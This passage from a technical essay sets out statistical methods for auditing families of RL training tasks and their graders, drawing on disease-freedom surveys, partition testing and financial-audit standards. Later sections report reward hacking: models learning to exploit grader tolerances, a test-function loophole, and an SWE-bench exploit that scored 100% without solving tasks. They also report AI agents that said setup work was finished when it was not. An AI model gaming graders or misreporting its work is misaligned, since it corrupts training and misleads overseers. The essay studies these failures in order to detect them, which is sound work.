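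Allocating the sample is harder when families differ greatly in size. In Prime Intellect's full collection, a proportional sample of 400 would include about 92 tasks from the largest family and, on average, a twentieth of a task from the smallest. The auditor can combine the smallest families into one stratum, or give small families more than their share and correct for this with weights. However, an allocation that gives a good estimate may be a poor one for finding flaws.

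An auditor who has already drawn a simple random sample can sometimes recover part of the gain by weighting the results to match each family's known share of the collection. But a sample of 400 tasks from a collection of 200 families would miss about 27 families, so the auditor would first have to merge families into larger groups.

Systematic sampling easily spreads a sample over all families. The auditor sorts the list by family, picks a random starting point among the first 250 tasks and takes every 250th task from there, which gives two tasks from every family of 500. According to Montaquila and Kalton, sorting similar items together in this way can reduce the variance much as stratification does.

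However, the order of tasks within each family can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose B's generators list their tasks from easy to hard, and the flaws affect only the 50 hardest tasks in each flawed family. If the starting point is between 201 and 250, the sample includes a flawed task from each of the 100 flawed families, and the estimated flaw rate is 25%. Any other starting point gives an estimate of zero. The standard error is 10 points, almost five times that of reading 50 tasks in each of 8 families. Shuffling the tasks within each family before sampling prevents this.

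### What a standard error of zero assumes

The stratified sample of A has no sampling error only because every task in a flawed family is flawed, so it doesn't matter which two tasks the auditor reads from each family. If only 90% of the tasks in each of the ten flawed families were flawed, the standard error would be 0.34 points, still less than a third of the error of a simple random sample.

The standard error is zero only if the reviewer also never misses a flaw. Suppose the reviewer notices 80% of flaws, with each miss independent of the others. The estimates then average 4% instead of 5%, with a standard error of 0.45 points. In about three of the ten flawed families, the reviewer would pass one task and reject the other. An auditor who knows that the flaw is in a shared grader and affects every task in the family could tell from such a split that the reviewer missed a flaw.

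If the misses follow families, there is no such sign. Suppose the reviewer never recognises the fault in two of the ten flawed graders. Every stratified sample then gives a flaw rate of exactly 4%, no family shows a split, and the calculated standard error is zero. Even reading the whole collection in the same way would give 4%.

*Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations* (Sancibrián, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the quantity of interest may remain hidden even if the researcher samples the entire population. Its corrections to the standard error require repeated measurements that are only weakly dependent on each other. A second review by the same language model may not meet this condition, because the model can make the same mistake twice. If the first reviewer only tried sample answers, a second reviewer who reads the grader's code is more likely to provide independent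 information.

### Comparisons within the same families

Clustering can also make comparisons more precise, as the data in *Who Gets Named* illustrate. Each prompt asked for an estate agent, a car salesperson or an insurance broker, and the study recorded whether the answer named an individual. Each prompt received 20 answers, five from each of four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9.

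This inflation matters in comparisons between prompts. The models named someone in 36.7% of their answers to nine English prompts, compared with 15.6% of their answers to exact translations into a local language. Treating the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.0000073, so a gap this large would almost never arise if the language made no difference. Accounting for these prompts' design effect of 6.5 raises the p-value to 0.074, and the evidence is no longer conclusive.

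The same clustering helps when comparing models. Some prompts tend to elicit names from every model, and because all four models answered all the prompts, much of this variation cancels out in the difference between two models. Statisticians call prompts used this way blocks. Grok 4.5 named someone in 38.0% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8%. If the answers were independent, this gap would be about 6 times its standard error. A test that compares the models within each prompt gives a value of 7.5. Applying the design effect of 5.9 would have lowered the 6 to about 2.5, making a very clear difference look only moderately strong.

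An auditor can use families as blocks to compare two review methods. Suppose both methods catch every flaw in collection A. If the auditor applies each method to two tasks in each of 100 families, assigning the families to methods at random, one method will usually get more of the ten flawed families. The difference between the estimated flaw rates has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, even though the methods are equally good. If the auditor instead applies each method to one task from each of the 200 families, both estimates are exactly 5%.

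Abadie and colleagues' argument about experiments applies to the first of these plans. When a researcher assigns whole groups to a treatment, the standard errors have to allow for clustering, even if the individuals are a random sample. So if an audit team gives each reviewer a separate set of generators to save time learning the code, it can't use ordinary standard errors to judge which reviewer finds more flaws.

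## How many families, and how many tasks in each, are needed to find a flaw?

Some auditors only want a good chance of finding a serious flaw if one exists, and don't need a precise flaw rate. To find one, the sample has to include a flawed task and the reviewer has to recognise the flaw. The number of tasks this takes depends on how many families are flawed and how often the flaw appears in them.

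### Two ways to miss a flaw

Suppose an auditor draws *a* families at random and reads *m* tasks in each. The auditor can miss a flaw by drawing only sound families, or by drawing a flawed family but reading only tasks from it that look fine.

In a flawed family, a task has the flaw with probability q, the within-family flaw rate, and the reviewer notices it with probability s, the review sensitivity. One reading therefore reveals the flaw with probability sq, and all m readings miss it with probability (1 − sq)ᵐ. A randomly drawn family is flawed with probability π, so it produces a finding with probability π[1 − (1 − sq)ᵐ]. The chance that at least one of the *a* families produces a finding is

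1 − (1 − π[1 − (1 − sq)ᵐ])ᵃ

The next table gives the number of families needed for a 95% chance of finding a flaw, with the total number of tasks in brackets. The first column of results is for collection A, where 5% of families are flawed and every task in those families has the flaw. In the middle column, 5% of families are flawed, a fifth of their tasks have the flaw, and the reviewer notices 80% of flaws. The last column is for collection B, where half of the families are flawed and a tenth of their tasks have the flaw. The first and last columns assume that the reviewer notices every flaw.

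| Tasks read per family | π = 5%, sq = 1 | π = 5%, q = 20%, s = 80% | π = 50%, q = 10%, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 (59) | 373 (373) | 59 (59) |
| 5 | 59 (295) | 102 (510) | 14 (70) |
| 10 | 59 (590) | 72 (720) | 8 (80) |
| 20 | 59 (1,180) | 61 (1,220) | 6 (120) |

If one reading always reveals the flaw, 59 families with one task each are enough, the same number as for independent tasks, and reading more tasks from those families adds nothing. In the middle column, reading five tasks per family instead of one cuts the number of families from 373 to 102 but raises the number of tasks from 373 to 510. One task per family always needs the fewest tasks, because a second task from the same family helps only if the family is flawed and the first reading missed it. In B, reading several tasks per family loses little, since ten tasks in each of 8 families do nearly as well as one task in each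 of 59.

If 5% of families are flawed, an audit must sample at least 59 families to have a 95% chance of finding a flaw, no matter how many tasks it samples from each. An auditor who samples only 20 families will miss every flawed family 36% of the time, even if a perfect reviewer reads every task in them.

### How vets show that livestock are free of disease

Vets have the same problem when a country must survey its herds to show a trading partner that they don't carry a disease. Kopacka's *FFD* describes software for planning these surveys and credits the method to two 1998 papers by Cameron and Baldock. Herds correspond to families, animals to tasks, and the sensitivity of the diagnostic test to s. Some diseases reach few herds but infect many animals in each, much as a faulty grader affects few families but many tasks in each. OIE's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the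 international code on animal health, says that infection usually clusters and that a survey's design and analysis should both account for this.

The surveyor first picks a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of disease that the survey should reliably detect. In one of Kopacka's examples, the survey must detect infection with 95% probability if 0.2% of 15,000 herds are infected. Kopacka assumes that a fifth of the animals in an infected herd carry the disease and that the test catches 90% of them. Kopacka chooses to test up to 7 animals per herd, enough for at least a 70% chance of detecting infection in an infected herd. The survey then needs 2,036 herds.

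The formula above would give 2,139 herds, because it treats the supply of herds as endless. Cameron and Baldock's method uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing herds without replacement. The difference matters more in a small collection. If 10 of 200 families are wholly flawed, as in A, 51 families are enough, rather than the 59 given by the formula. In the middle column of the table, reading one task per family would require 373 families, but the collection has only 200. Reading one task in each of the 200 families would find a flaw only 83% of the time, while reading two in each would find one 97% of the time.

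The number of animals to test hardly depends on the size of the herd. Kopacka's example requires 6 animals from a herd of 7 to 31 and 7 from a herd of 32 to 300. Seven would also be enough for any larger herd if a fifth of the animals were infected. Similarly, a flaw that affects a fifth of the tasks is about equally easy to find in Prime Intellect's largest and smallest task sets.

Requiring near-certain detection within each infected herd greatly increases the number of animals to test. In an example from epiR, another software package for planning disease surveys, 0.5% of 20,000 herds are infected, 5% of the animals in each infected herd are infected, and the test detects 90% of infected animals. A 95% chance of detecting infection in any infected herd sampled requires testing 66 animals in each of 622 herds, or about 41,000 animals. Testing one animal per herd would give the same overall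 chance of detection with about 13,100 animals, but would require visiting 21 times as many herds.

#### False alarms

The formula assumes that the reviewer never calls a sound task flawed. If false alarms are possible, one positive result is only weak evidence of a flaw. In another epiR example, a disease is present in 5% of 5,000 herds, and the test gives a false positive for 2% of healthy herds. The survey then needs 221 herds instead of 65, and the disease counts as detected only if at least 8 herds test positive.

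Surveyors usually avoid this by rechecking every positive result. Ausvet's *Analysis of simple 2-stage freedom survey*, a calculator from an Australian animal-health consultancy, assumes that further investigation has ruled out all false positives. But the extra checks can reject real cases. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health agency, warns that a protocol with almost no false positives will be less sensitive, and that the sample size must allow for this. The same applies to audits that count a flaw only after someone has produced a wrong answer that the grader accepts. If the reviewer suspects 90% of flaws but can produce such an answer for only two thirds of those, s is 60%.

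#### Families that differ, and mistakes that repeat

The formula also uses the same q for every flawed family. If half of the flawed families have the flaw in 2% of their tasks and the other half in 38%, the average is still 20%, but an auditor who reads five tasks per family now needs 130 families instead of 102, because five tasks will rarely expose the flaw in a family where it affects only 2% of tasks. *Sample size calculations for disease freedom and prevalence estimation surveys* describes a Bayesian method that lets infected clusters differ in this way and allows for uncertainty about the accuracy of the test. A simpler precaution for an audit is to plan for the smallest q that would matter.

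A reviewer's mistakes may also follow families. A second task from the same family gives a reviewer who misses a fifth of flaws at random another chance to notice, but more tasks don't help if the reviewer can never recognise the flaw in that family. With ten tasks per family and q = 20%, the audit needs 72 families if the reviewer misses a fifth of flaws at random, and 83 if the reviewer can't recognise the flaw in a fifth of the flawed families. Reading every task in each sampled family would only reduce the 83 to 74. The KernelBench weakness that attackers never found without reading the code is an extreme case of a flaw that can't be recognised from the tasks alone.

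### How many tasks to read in each family

Checking one task per family requires the fewest tasks, but it may not take the least time. Suppose an auditor needs an hour to learn each family's code and install its software, then ten minutes to check each task. For the middle column of the table, checking one task per family would take 435 hours, five would take 187 and ten would take 192. Six or seven tasks per family would take the least time, 182 hours. Ausvet's calculator for this problem finds the least expensive combination of herds and animals for a given chance of detection.

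An auditor who wants to estimate the flaw rate needs a different calculation. Let c₁ be the cost of opening a family and c₂ the cost of checking a task, so that the audit costs C = a(c₁ + c₂m). The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/(am) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Replacing *a* with C/(c₁ + c₂m) gives

p(1 − p)/C × [c₁(1 − ρ)/m + c₂ρm + c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ)]

Only the first two terms in the brackets depend on m. The first shrinks as m grows, because the auditor opens fewer families for the same number of tasks. The second grows, because tasks from one family are partly redundant. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

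m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The table gives the result, rounded to whole tasks, for three ratios of opening time to checking time. If each check takes ten minutes, the ratios correspond to opening times of ten minutes, an hour and four hours.

| ρ | c₁/c₂ = 1 | c₁/c₂ = 6 | c₁/c₂ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives zero tasks per family when ρ is 1, but an auditor has to read at least one. The number of tasks per family doesn't need to be exact. At ρ = 0.05 and a cost ratio of 6, reading 5 tasks per family instead of 11 raises the variance by 14% for the same budget. Reading 20 raises it by 9%, and reading 50 raises it by 67%.

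This rule minimises the variance of the estimated flaw rate, not the chance of missing a flaw, and the two aims can conflict. In the earlier Reasoning Gym example, one generator was wholly flawed and twelve were flawed on a tenth of their tasks, which gave a ρ of 0.5. With a cost ratio of 6, the rule recommends two tasks per generator. An audit of two tasks from each of the 105 generators would expose the wholly flawed one, but it would have an 81% chance of missing each of the other twelve, so it would miss about ten of them. To have a 95% chance of catching a given one of the twelve, the audit would need 29 of its tasks, even if the reviewer notices every flaw.

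The rule recommends so few tasks because the wholly flawed generator accounts for most of the variance between families. Sampling so few suits a laboratory that wants to know how much of its training signal is wrong, but not engineers who want a list of programs to repair.

### What a clean audit shows

An auditor who reads 50 tasks in each of 8 families from collection A has about a two-in-three chance of finding no flawed tasks, even though the collection contains 5,000 of them.

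Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing its probability under two hypotheses, acceptable risk and elevated risk. A wholly sound collection always gives a clean result and A gives one 66% of the time, so a clean result is only about 1.5 times as likely from a sound collection as from A. An auditor who began with even odds between the two should therefore put the probability of a sound collection at 60% after a clean result on 400 tasks from 8 families. Starting from the same odds, a clean random sample of 59 tasks from the whole collection would raise that probability to 95%.

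In collection B, the 400 tasks would reveal a flaw more than 99% of the time, so a clean result would almost rule B out. An auditor who doesn't know how the flaws are spread therefore can't give a single confidence level for a clean audit. The Ausvet calculator takes a herd-level design prevalence, an animal-level design prevalence and the prior probability that the population is free of disease. An audit report needs the same information, such as "a 95% chance of finding a flaw if at least 5% of families are flawed and at least a fifth of their tasks are affected".

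Even then, a clean audit doesn't show that a collection has no flaws. According to the epiR documentation, only a perfect test on every member of a population can show that the population is free of disease, so a clean survey shows only that the prevalence is probably below the level the survey was designed to detect.

#### Upper bounds when the audit finds nothing

If tasks were independent, 400 clean readings would put the upper bound on the flaw rate at 0.7%. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Graubard and Korn (1998) adapted such bounds to clustered surveys that find few or no cases by replacing the actual sample size in the exact binomial formula with an effective one. In their limited simulations, these intervals contained the true value more reliably than intervals based on the normal distribution, a logit transformation or the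 Poisson distribution. They applied the method to HIV infection and cocaine use in American health surveys.

For a clean audit, the one-sided 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n*), where n* is the effective sample size. For 8 families of 50 tasks, it depends heavily on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 116 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 37 | 7.8% |
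| 0.5 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

The auditor can't estimate ρ from the clean sample, because every score is zero and nothing varies. Some software for American health surveys uses the actual sample size when there are no cases, which would give the 0.7% in the first row regardless of the true clustering. The auditor has to take ρ from earlier audits of similar code, or assume a high value to be safe.

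It is also unclear how widely the method applies. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* considers it for a 1999 survey of gambling in New Zealand, where an estimated 0.5% of people were pathological gamblers. That survey had small clusters and very uneven weights, unlike the surveys in Graubard and Korn's simulations. An audit that reads one or two tasks per family and gives large families more weight would have a similar design.

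The detection formula can also bound the flaw rate, using q instead of ρ. Reading fifty tasks in a flawed family will almost certainly expose a flaw that affects at least a tenth of its tasks. After 8 clean families, the share of flawed families could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Multiplying by q gives an upper bound on the flaw rate of 31% if flawed families are wholly flawed, 16% if they are half flawed and 3% if they are a tenth flawed. Reading more tasks in the same 8 families would barely change these figures. To lower the bound on the share of flawed families to 5%, the auditor has to sample 59 families and find them all clean.

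### When one task per family fails

So far, the families have all been about the same size. Now suppose a collection has one family of 90,000 tasks, 5% of them flawed, and 100 sound families of 100 tasks each. Of its 100,000 tasks, 4,500 are flawed.

An auditor who reads one task from each of the 101 families will find the flaw only 5% of the time, because just one of those tasks comes from the large family. With a simple random sample of 101 tasks, the auditor will find it 99% of the time, since about 91 of the tasks will come from the large family.

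A clean result from the first plan could also mislead. An auditor could correctly conclude that fewer than 5% of families are flawed, since fewer than 1% are, even though 4.5% of the tasks are flawed. The share of flawed tasks is more useful to a laboratory about to train on the collection. An auditor can estimate that share by drawing families with replacement, with probability proportional to their size, and reading one random task each time.

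### The debate over partition testing

Software engineers have argued over a similar choice since the 1970s. In *partition testing*, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes that should behave alike, then tries at least one input from each. In *random testing*, the tester ignores the classes. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two textbooks. Myers thought random testing was probably the worst method available, while Thayer and his co-authors recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos compared the methods by simulation in 1984 and found little difference, which surprised many people.

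Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated and extended these simulations. In the original set-up, each of 25 classes had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs and otherwise failed on less than 5% of them. One test per class did slightly better than 25 random tests, but 32 random tests matched it. They then varied the number of classes, the failure rates and how uniform the classes were, and found that within this model random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. They considered the average failure rate of about 4% much too high for released software, but it is close to the 5% in collections A and B.

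They also calculated the largest advantage partition testing could have when a random input is equally likely to fall in any class. If one class always fails and the others never do, one test per class is certain to find the failure. The same number of random tests finds it about 63% of the time when there are many classes. An audit would show a similar gap if the collection had many equally sized families and the tasks from just one generator were all flawed.

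The comparison changes when random tests rarely reach some classes. Hamlet and Taylor simulated such "hidden" classes with different failure rates. When 10% of the inputs in these classes failed, one test per class found a failure 88% of the time. Partition and random testing were equally good when the failure rate was about 1 in 100,000, and random testing did better below that. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by putting more tests where failures are likely. The uniformity of the classes mattered much less. In one experiment, varying it reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

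Reading one task per family finds flaws more often than random sampling does if they are in small generators that random sampling would seldom reach, but it wastes nearly all the effort if they are in a huge generator, as in the 90,000-task example.

#### Why proportional samples are safe

Weyuker and Jeng gave the first formal analysis in 1991. Chen and colleagues recount that this analysis showed partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, depending on where the failures are. Partition testing is never worse if all the classes are the same size and the tester draws the same number of inputs from each.

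Chen and Yu later extended this result to classes of different sizes, as long as the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. To prove it for audits, suppose family i contains a share wᵢ of all tasks and has a flaw rate pᵢ. A proportional sample of n tasks takes nwᵢ from family i, so its chance of missing every flaw is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^(nwᵢ) over all families. This is the nth power of a weighted geometric mean of the values 1 − pᵢ. For a random sample, the chance is the nth power of their weighted arithmetic mean, 1 − p. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the proportional sample is never more likely to miss every flaw. The two chances are equal if every family has the same flaw rate.

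Chen and Yu also proved that only proportional allocation has this guarantee. Any other allocation takes less than a proportional share from some class, and it can do worse than random testing if the only failures are a few inputs in that class. Chen and colleagues stress that proportional sampling isn't always the best method. An auditor who knows where flaws are likely can do better.

Sampling families in exact proportion to their size often requires fractions of a task. In a sample of 101, each small family in the earlier example would contribute about a tenth of a task. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with one test in every class and then adds each further test to the class with the lowest sampling rate. With only 101 tasks, it would stop after one per family, which finds the flaw 5% of the time. With 200 tasks, it would add the other 99 to the large family, bringing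 that family's total to 100 and the chance of finding the flaw to 99.4%. In this example, an auditor can therefore cover every small family, provided enough tasks remain for the large one.

An auditor can also divide the collection into as many equal blocks as there are tasks to read, and draw one task from each. In collection A, a random sample of 40 tasks misses every flaw 12.9% of the time. With 40 blocks of five whole families each, the chance of a miss drops to 10.7% if the ten flawed families are in ten different blocks. If they fill two blocks, the audit is certain to find a flaw. Chen and colleagues report that this method improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, and by 27% at most, when tested on published programs with planted errors.

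#### Looking where flaws are likely

Vets also concentrate their tests on the herds most at risk. In an epiR example, dairy herds are five times as likely to have a disease as beef herds, and mixed herds are three times as likely. Dairy and mixed herds make up a fifth of the population, but the surveyor takes 80% of the sample from them. With a test that detects 95% of cases, this plan needs 147 herds for a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 1% of herds have it. By the same calculation, a simple random sample would need 314.

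An auditor might similarly read more tasks from new generators, or from those whose graders parse free text. But the saving depends on estimating the relative risks correctly. If all three kinds of herd were equally at risk, testing the 147 herds would detect the disease only about 75% of the time.

A targeted audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests meant to provoke failures from tests meant to justify confidence in everyday use, which must represent that use. Under one model, they found that partition testing needed many times more tests than random testing to justify the same confidence, because confidence in the whole program requires even greater confidence in each part. They had doubts about the model's assumptions, but a similar effect occurs in audits. Ruling out a 1% flaw rate in a whole collection takes 299 clean random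 tasks, but ruling it out separately in each of 200 large families takes 59,800, because every family needs its own 299.

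## Should an audit sample generator families or individual tasks?

Testing each of 200 families separately takes many tasks, but the tasks in a family share code, which an auditor only has to read once. An auditor who wants to estimate the flaw rate should draw individual tasks from the whole collection. An auditor who wants to list the faulty programs should read each family's code and check a few of its tasks. Each method misses faults that another would find, so a large audit should combine them.

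### How to list the families

The auditor records each task's generator, grader function, parser, container image and harness version. Import statements show which files a grader can load, but they include files it never uses and can miss code it loads while running. Running a task under a tracer, a tool that logs every function call, shows what that task used but not what other tasks might use. Using both methods gives a fuller list.

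The auditor then computes a hash of each piece of code, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. Tasks whose graders have the same hash belong to the same grader family. Renaming one variable changes the hash, so the auditor should also look for near-identical code to avoid counting slightly different copies of one faulty parser as unrelated programs.

The fingerprint has to cover settings as well as code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning. One study audited mathematics graders on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, and two configurations of one library disagreed on almost half of them.

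Some families don't show up in a grader's code. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes over 10,000 tasks in 200 software applications, or about 50 per application. All tasks for an application share one script that installs it and another that configures it, so these families are easy to trace. But a strong language model wrote a few seed tasks for each application, and a cheaper model wrote the rest using the seeds as examples. A mistaken assumption in a seed could spread to the tasks based on it, and an auditor could trace the connection only with a log of which seeds the cheaper model saw.

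Tasks can also inherit flawed data. Wang, Wu and colleagues built 341 tasks on simulated personal computers in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026). A coding agent writes each simulated person's history one day at a time, starting from a copy of the previous day's files and databases. A wrong record from the third day can therefore carry over to every later day, so tasks set on different days can share a flaw even though each has its own grader.

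### Tasks in several families at once

The simulated computers draw on 15 websites and 8 other services, and each simulated person uses about five of each, so a single task may belong to several families. This overlap helps an auditor because one task can test several shared components. The auditor can choose tasks one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most untested components, until the sample has covered each component often enough.

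Overlap complicates the standard error if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about families outside the sample. Two tasks may be alike because they share a generator, a grader or both. *Multiway clustering* accounts for all three cases. The auditor adds the variance clustered by generator to the variance clustered by grader, then subtracts the variance clustered by the combination of the two, because the first two terms count pairs of tasks that share both twice.

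Suppose an auditor reads 100 tasks, one for each pairing of ten generators with ten graders. One grader is faulty, so its ten tasks are all flawed, and the estimated flaw rate is 10%. The standard error depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| By generator | 0 |
| By grader | 9.5 points |
| Both (multiway) | 9.0 points |

Every generator has exactly one flawed task, so the generators look identical and grouping by generator gives zero. If each generator used only one grader, the generator term and the subtracted term would cancel, and the multiway result would equal the result by grader. None of this applies to a simple random sample used to estimate the existing collection's flaw rate.

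### When provenance is missing

If a supplier delivers only the prompts and a scoring service, the auditor can still infer some families. Replacing the numbers and names in each prompt with blanks often reveals a common template. To find tasks that may share a grader, the auditor can send every task the same kinds of awkward reply, such as an empty one, the right answer followed by a full stop, or two contradictory answers, and group the tasks by which replies earn a reward. Matching patterns suggest shared code but don't prove it.

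When it is unclear whether groups of tasks belong to the same family, the safer choice depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for flaws should keep the groups separate. If they turn out to be one family, the auditor has only read a few extra tasks, whereas merging ten real families into one could leave nine of them unsampled. For a clustered standard error, merging is usually safer, because splitting a real family leaves out the correlation between its parts.

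A random sample of the whole collection doesn't depend on these guesses, so auditors should give it a larger share of their effort when provenance is poor.

### What each method finds and misses

One mathematics grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would have this effect. Suppose such a grader scores a family of 500 tasks in a collection of 100,000, and 2% of the family's answers are that large. Then only ten of the 100,000 tasks are flawed, and a reviewer who draws one of them must also think to try an answer that is off by one. A reviewer who reads the grader instead can see the tolerance and work out when it becomes too loose.

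The next table gives the chance that a sample of 400 tasks includes at least one flawed task, for this fault and two others. It compares a random sample of tasks with a sample of two tasks from each of 200 families of very different sizes.

| Where the fault is | 400 random tasks | 2 tasks from each of 200 families |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the tasks in a family of 20,000 | 98% | 10% |
| Every task in a family of 50 | 18% | 100% |
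| 2% of the tasks in a family of 500 | 4% | 4% |

As in the debate over partition testing, each plan does well where the other does badly. But neither is likely to find a rare fault in a small family, which is a reason to read the code.

Code can look right and still fail when it runs. Aggarwal and colleagues used AI agents to write the setup scripts for their applications. The agents often stopped early, used placeholder data or left an application on the wrong starting screen, and they were unreliable when they said they had finished. A second agent caught such failures by checking screenshots and logs from the running software. Reading the code also tends to miss faults that depend on load or timing, such as the cache that returns old data only when many tasks run at once.

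Some checks on running software take little enough compute to run on every task. Wang, Wu and their co-authors keep a simulated computer only if two independent replays of its setup produce the same state. This detects unstable setups, but a setup that produces the same error every time would pass.

If language models read the code, adding more of them may help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that the nine votes amounted to about two independent ones. A person or a different method, such as running the grader on planted wrong answers, may add more than a tenth model.

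### How financial auditors test automated controls

Financial auditors have long treated shared software differently from repeated human work. They test a company's controls, which are the checks that employees or software carry out to keep its accounts accurate. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for these tests.

PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which a later standard replaced, gives an example in which software matches customers' payments to their accounts and lists the payments it can't match, and an employee works through the list each day. The auditor follows only one item through the software, because a computer works systematically, but repeats the employee's work for 25 of the daily lists.

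"One item" can still mean several tests. In another example, software pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery. The auditor tries one of each kind of transaction that the software should block: a delivery without an order, a duplicate invoice, a supplier that isn't on file, and an invoice that differs from the order by more than 10 pieces or $1,000. The equivalent for a grader would be one test for each of its rules.

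In both examples, the auditor also examines the software itself by recording the names, sizes and locations of the program files, comparing their compilation dates with the installation date, and testing the company's controls over who can change programs or data.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard, keeps the principle but omits the numbers. It allows *benchmarking*, in which an auditor tests an automated control once and can then skip the same tests in later years. To do this, the auditor must verify that the control hasn't changed, and the company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested.

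The standard also warns that a control may depend on data outside the program, such as a table of interest rates, and that auditors must retest the control from time to time. For example, a control written for positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear in the file. The parser that ignores minus signs would fail in the same way if a change to a generator's settings allowed negative answers.

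For training tasks, a matching hash can show that a grader is unchanged, and a locked code repository can control changes to it. The auditor also has to keep the settings, stored answers and container image constant, because an unchanged grader can give different results if any of these change.

Another rule in the standard supports examining graders directly. An auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, and has to test the control itself. Likewise, a random sample of tasks with no flaws can show that flaws are rare in the collection, but not that any particular grader is sound.

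### Does the rule hold for graders under attack?

The precedent applies to a grader that is a fixed program a model can't alter, as long as the replies it grades stay much the same. Many graders don't meet these conditions.

If the model can write to the place where the grader runs, the company's equivalent of access control has failed, and the auditor can't rely on earlier tests. The SWE-bench exploit that scored 100% without solving a task used this kind of access. Testing only one item is also unjustified when the grader is a language model, because it may not treat identical inputs the same way. The MCP-Atlas judge, for example, sometimes changed its verdict when given the same input again.

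Training also changes the answers a grader receives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums from Reasoning Gym with deliberately faulty graders. One grader accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct answer. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers it received. Its code had not changed, but the model had learned to give answers within the tolerance. An error rate measured before training would soon have been far too low.

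Gupta and Joshi report that a grader judging answers without a stored solution rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so the size of this effect during training is largely unknown.

Financial auditors face adversaries too. The PCAOB tells them to vary their tests from year to year to make them hard to predict, and warns that collusion or management override can defeat a control. But a dishonest employee has to find a gap and risk discovery with each attempt, while a model in training makes thousands of attempts and the training code reinforces whatever earns a reward.

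The rule therefore justifies running a few tests per grader for faults that affect ordinary replies, but not assuming that the grader will withstand training. If the hash, settings and image are unchanged, the auditor doesn't need to reread the code, but should still check samples of recently rewarded replies as training proceeds.

### Weighting by size and by training exposure

Drawing tasks with equal chance estimates the share of *tasks* that are flawed. A laboratory may care more about the share of *training* that uses flawed tasks. If eₜ is the number of times training will use task t, and fₜ is 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one, that share is

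Σ eₜfₜ / Σ eₜ

An auditor can estimate it by drawing each task with probability proportional to eₜ and taking the plain average of the results.

Suppose a collection has 100 equally large generators, one of which produces only flawed tasks, and the laboratory takes 20% of its training prompts from that one. The flaw rate is 1% by task and 20% by exposure. A random sample of 59 tasks would include a flawed task only 45% of the time, whereas a sample of the same size weighted by exposure would almost certainly include one.

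Family size is a good substitute for exposure only if training uses all tasks about equally often. With a difficulty schedule, nobody knows the exposures in advance. The auditor can estimate them from a short trial run and then sample again from the log of the full run. Weighting by size or exposure undersamples small or rarely used generators, so the auditor should still sample a minimum number of tasks from every family.

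Exposure counts can also mislead because some attempts have no effect. If all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, group-relative training learns nothing from them. Otherwise, the effect depends on how many attempts pass. When k out of K attempts pass, each one that passes gets an advantage, or weight in the update, of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)]

If only one of 16 attempts passes, that pass has a weight of 3.75. If eight pass, each has a weight of 0.97, and if fifteen pass, each has a weight of 0.25. A wrong answer is therefore reinforced most strongly when it earns the only reward in its group.

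Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used this pattern to decide which replies to check during training. They trained a model on programming problems with a cheap grader that had a loophole: the model could supply its own test function, and the grader would run it. A more expensive grader could recognise this cheating but could check only a third of the replies that passed. Training started from a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its replies. The table gives the share of replies that cheated in the last ten of 40 training steps, over three runs of each plan:

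| Replies sent to the expensive grader | Replies that cheated |
|---|---|
| All passing replies in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |
| All passing replies in randomly ordered groups | 36–52% |
| Individual passing replies at random | 46–56% |

Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many checks as the random plans, because the number of checks fell as cheating declined. But it worked better than checking random groups only when a caught reply got a heavy penalty, rather than the same reward as an ordinary failure.

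Li and colleagues chose among replies, not among tasks or families. The ranking can change for an auditor who reviews whole tasks, because one review of a flawed task covers all the wrong replies that passed. If all the passes in a group of 16 replies are undeserved, their combined weight is 3.75 for one or fifteen passes and 7.75 for eight. If each task takes about the same effort to review, the auditor might therefore start with tasks that the model passes about half the time.

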